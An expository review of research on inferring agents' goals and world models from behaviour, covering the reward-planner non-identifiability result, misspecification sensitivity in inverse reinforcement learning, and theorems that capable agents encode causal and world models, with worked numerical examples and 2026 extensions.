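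- The reward is −1 for pulling the right arm and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The same constructions work for any policy, and every sensible explanation of an agent's behavior has an opposite that fits the behavior equally well. If a person wants coins and plans fairly well, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The new reward and planner describe someone who hates coins and plans terribly, but behaves exactly the same. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help us tell the two explanations apart, because we can treat all the environments as one larger one and repeat the construction.

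Choosing the simplest explanation may not exclude the three pairs above, because each is nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can turn any fitting pair into the policy by running the planner on the reward, and another can turn the policy into any of the three pairs. If the simplest fitting pair takes 10,000 bits and the two conversions together take 200, each of the three takes at most 10,200 bits.

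They conjecture that an explanation people would accept is much longer, since it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Their argument for this is mostly qualitative. But even without the conjecture, the reversed explanation is a problem for any preference for simplicity, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to a program's length. The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol, but only if they already knew the correct pair.

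The consequences could be serious for an assistant that tries to serve someone's goals. Whatever policy it adopts, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

### Assumptions about human biases

People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation alone, which the two call normative assumptions. A programmer could build similar assumptions into an algorithm. But agreement doesn't prove that the assumptions are true, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

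Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman include specific biases in their model of the agent in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their algorithm infers a person's preferences together with possible false beliefs and time inconsistency, such as planning to resist a temptation and then giving in. In one experiment, they showed people the route someone took to a place to eat and asked them to explain it. The algorithm's three most likely kinds of explanation matched the participants', with false beliefs and preferences ranked above time inconsistency in both cases. The method can only find biases that its designers included.

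Resource-rational analysis, which the third view relies on, might supply a planner by deriving people's biases from their limited time and memory. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also say it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they reject.

A wrong assumption about the planner can badly distort the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out exactly when this happens. Suppose an algorithm assumes that a function f turns rewards into behaviour, but the real function is g. The algorithm is robust to this mistake if the rewards R₁ and R₂ are close whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂). Their main distance measure is zero only if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse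 Reinforcement Learning* (2022), classed reward functions only as equivalent or not, so its results don't separate small errors from large ones.

Some wrong assumptions about how an agent chooses are harmless. In a common model, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how consistently the agent picks the best one. An observer who assumes the wrong β infers rewards that are all too large or too small by the same factor, so their order is still right.

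A mistake about an agent's patience can do much more damage. Suppose an agent multiplies the value of a reward by 0.95 for each step of delay, and chooses equally often between a small reward now and a larger one in 50 steps. The larger reward is then worth 13 times as much to the agent as the smaller one. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 infers that it is worth only 1.65 times as much. If both rewards were available at once, an assistant relying on this estimate would trade the larger one for two of the smaller, losing about 85% of the value. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

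### What an adaptable agent must know about causes

We can infer much more from an agent that performs well in many situations. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model gives the probabilities of outcomes both when we leave the environment alone and when we intervene in it.

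Suppose an agent must guess whether a lamp is on, and scores 1 if it is right. We fix the lamp's switch in the "on" position and want to find the probability p that the lamp is then on. We tell the agent that, with probability q, we will turn the lamp off directly, so the lamp is on with probability (1 − q)p. As we raise q, an optimal agent changes its guess from "on" to "off" when this probability falls to 1/2. If it changes at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

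We can repeat the test with the switch fixed to "off". If the agent's guesses change, the switch affects the lamp. If the lamp controlled the switch instead, moving the switch by hand would not change the guesses.

A suboptimal agent gives us a less exact estimate. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may change its guess when the lamp's probability is anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, so our estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. We may also fail to detect weak causal connections.

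The theorem assumes that we know the agent's goal. It covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifications and forecasts. It also excludes a few finely balanced environments in which some variables never affect the best decision.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that are fixed over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent observes the state and follows a deterministic policy.

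A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a room and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance. If the best possible agent reaches a goal only half of the time, that goal counts against the agent only if it succeeds less often than that.

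To estimate the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′, we can use the following procedure:

1. Give the agent the task of returning to s and taking action a there N times.
2. Let it choose between two ways to succeed. If its very first action is a, it succeeds if s′ follows at most k times. If its first action is some other action b, it succeeds if s′ follows more than k times.
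3. Record the first action, and repeat with larger values of k.
4. Find the smallest k for which the agent chooses "at most k", and estimate P as k/N.

Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30% of the time, and N is 10. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. An optimal robot therefore bets on "more than k" for k = 0, 1 and 2 and switches at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of up to 50% might switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so its estimate must be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. It would not switch at k = 1, for example, because betting on "at most one" would succeed only 15% of the time, while betting on "more than one" would succeed 85% of the time.

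In general, let X be the number of times that s′ follows. If the agent switches at k, both the chance that X ≤ k and the chance that X ≥ k must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). With δ = 0, this makes k a median of X. For larger δ, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, implies that k is within √(NP(1−P)/(1−δ)) of NP. Each trial adds two steps to the goal, and the initial choice adds one, so n = 2N + 1. Dividing by N then gives the error bound:

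|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

For P = 0.5, where the bound is loosest, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | Failure rate up to 10% | Failure rate up to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.224 |
| 901 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

An agent that does very badly on very long goals can reveal as much as one that does well on shorter goals. The bound is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001, an estimate from an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of depth 101 could be off by 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability.

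The theorem does not apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. If the robot needs the door to open on its next action, it only has to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It would push whether the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals puts no limits on any single transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were.

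### Testing the extraction procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. For the most experienced agents, increasing the depth from 10 to 200 reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.031, but a depth of 600 brought no further improvement.

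Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. But these agents already planned with explicit learned models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist. It does not test whether agents without explicit models acquire one.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses a model to plan. A huge table that listed the right first action for every goal would contain the same information. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model.

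### Why these results are compatible

Such theorems are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the two start from different information. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to find a goal, and also needs an assumption about the planner. Richens and colleagues use a policy and known goals to find a model. They can leave the planner unspecified because they assume that the agent usually succeeds.

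We can apply the same approach to the slot machine by paying a coin for each loss instead of each win. The agent that wants to lose still pulls the right arm. The agent with the false belief switches to the left arm because it expects more losses there. The agent with the sign error also switches, because the left arm now has the lower expected payoff. To separate those two, we can offer a choice between one coin and nothing. The agent with the sign error takes nothing. Two more choices with different payoffs therefore distinguish three explanations that all fit the first pull.

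This works because we considered only three simple agents. A stranger planner could also fit all the choices. Even a consistently successful agent could be described as one that wants to fail but chooses actions that work against that goal. The theorems still hold under that description because they depend only on whether the agent achieves the goals we set.

Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues its goals well according to its own model, even if that model is false. The same procedure then recovers that model. This would be useful for studying mistaken agents, but we have to assume that they plan fairly well, so we can't use it to determine whether a failure came from bad planning. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) similarly assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive limits on how well we can predict what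 it will do in new environments from its past behaviour.

### Extensions and criticisms from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or don't observe the full state. For random policies, the failure rate must be below 50%, because a robot that flips a coin to decide its first bet, and then carries out the trials, succeeds exactly half of the time whatever P is. Its chance of success is therefore always at least half of the best possible, although its bets contain no information about the door. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

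*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret. A wrong bet then adds the most regret when one option is clearly better. If one bet succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, an agent with 5% regret on that choice picks the wrong one at most 5.6% of the time. If the chances are 55% and 45%, it may be wrong up to 27.5% of the time. An agent can also have low average regret while knowing nothing about a few transitions, so the error bound includes a term that is proportional to the average regret and does not shrink as goals get longer.

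When an agent can't observe the full state, its behaviour may not identify a unique set of hidden variables, as in pure prediction, because different hidden processes may require the same behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. Nayebi therefore proves only that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that require clearly different bets.

Nayebi also shows that even perfect performance doesn't reveal counterfactuals, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose pushing and pulling each open a door half the time. Both might work on the same occasions, or pulling might work exactly when pushing fails. An agent that tries one action at a time can succeed equally well in both cases.

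Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the assumption of a single failure rate for all goals. They prove that for a suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal, no failure rate below 100% holds for goals of every depth. For example, if an agent does 5% worse than the best possible at one step, and a goal requires that step 100 times, its chance of success is 0.6% of the best possible. We therefore can't make the model extracted from a given suboptimal agent as accurate as we like by setting longer goals, because the agent's failure rate may approach 100%.

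Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. If the failure rate is below 50% on goals that depend only on that transition, the error is at most

[1/(2(n+1)) + δP(1−P)] / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, this bound is 0.037 for goals of depth 101, about half that of Richens and colleagues. For goals of depth 901, it is 0.032, which is worse than their 0.025, because the term with δ does not shrink as goals get longer. The test also requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it. We can therefore use it to check whether an agent knows something we already know, but not to learn about the environment from an agent that knows more than we do.

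The test was also tried on agents in a maze with 625 states. An agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed. The agents also planned with explicit models that they had learned from limited experience.

Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy would do well. The agent might believe this false model, or it might have an accurate model and plan badly. Lu and colleagues make no claim about which is true where their test fails. Richens and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internal activations might reveal knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show because it plans badly.
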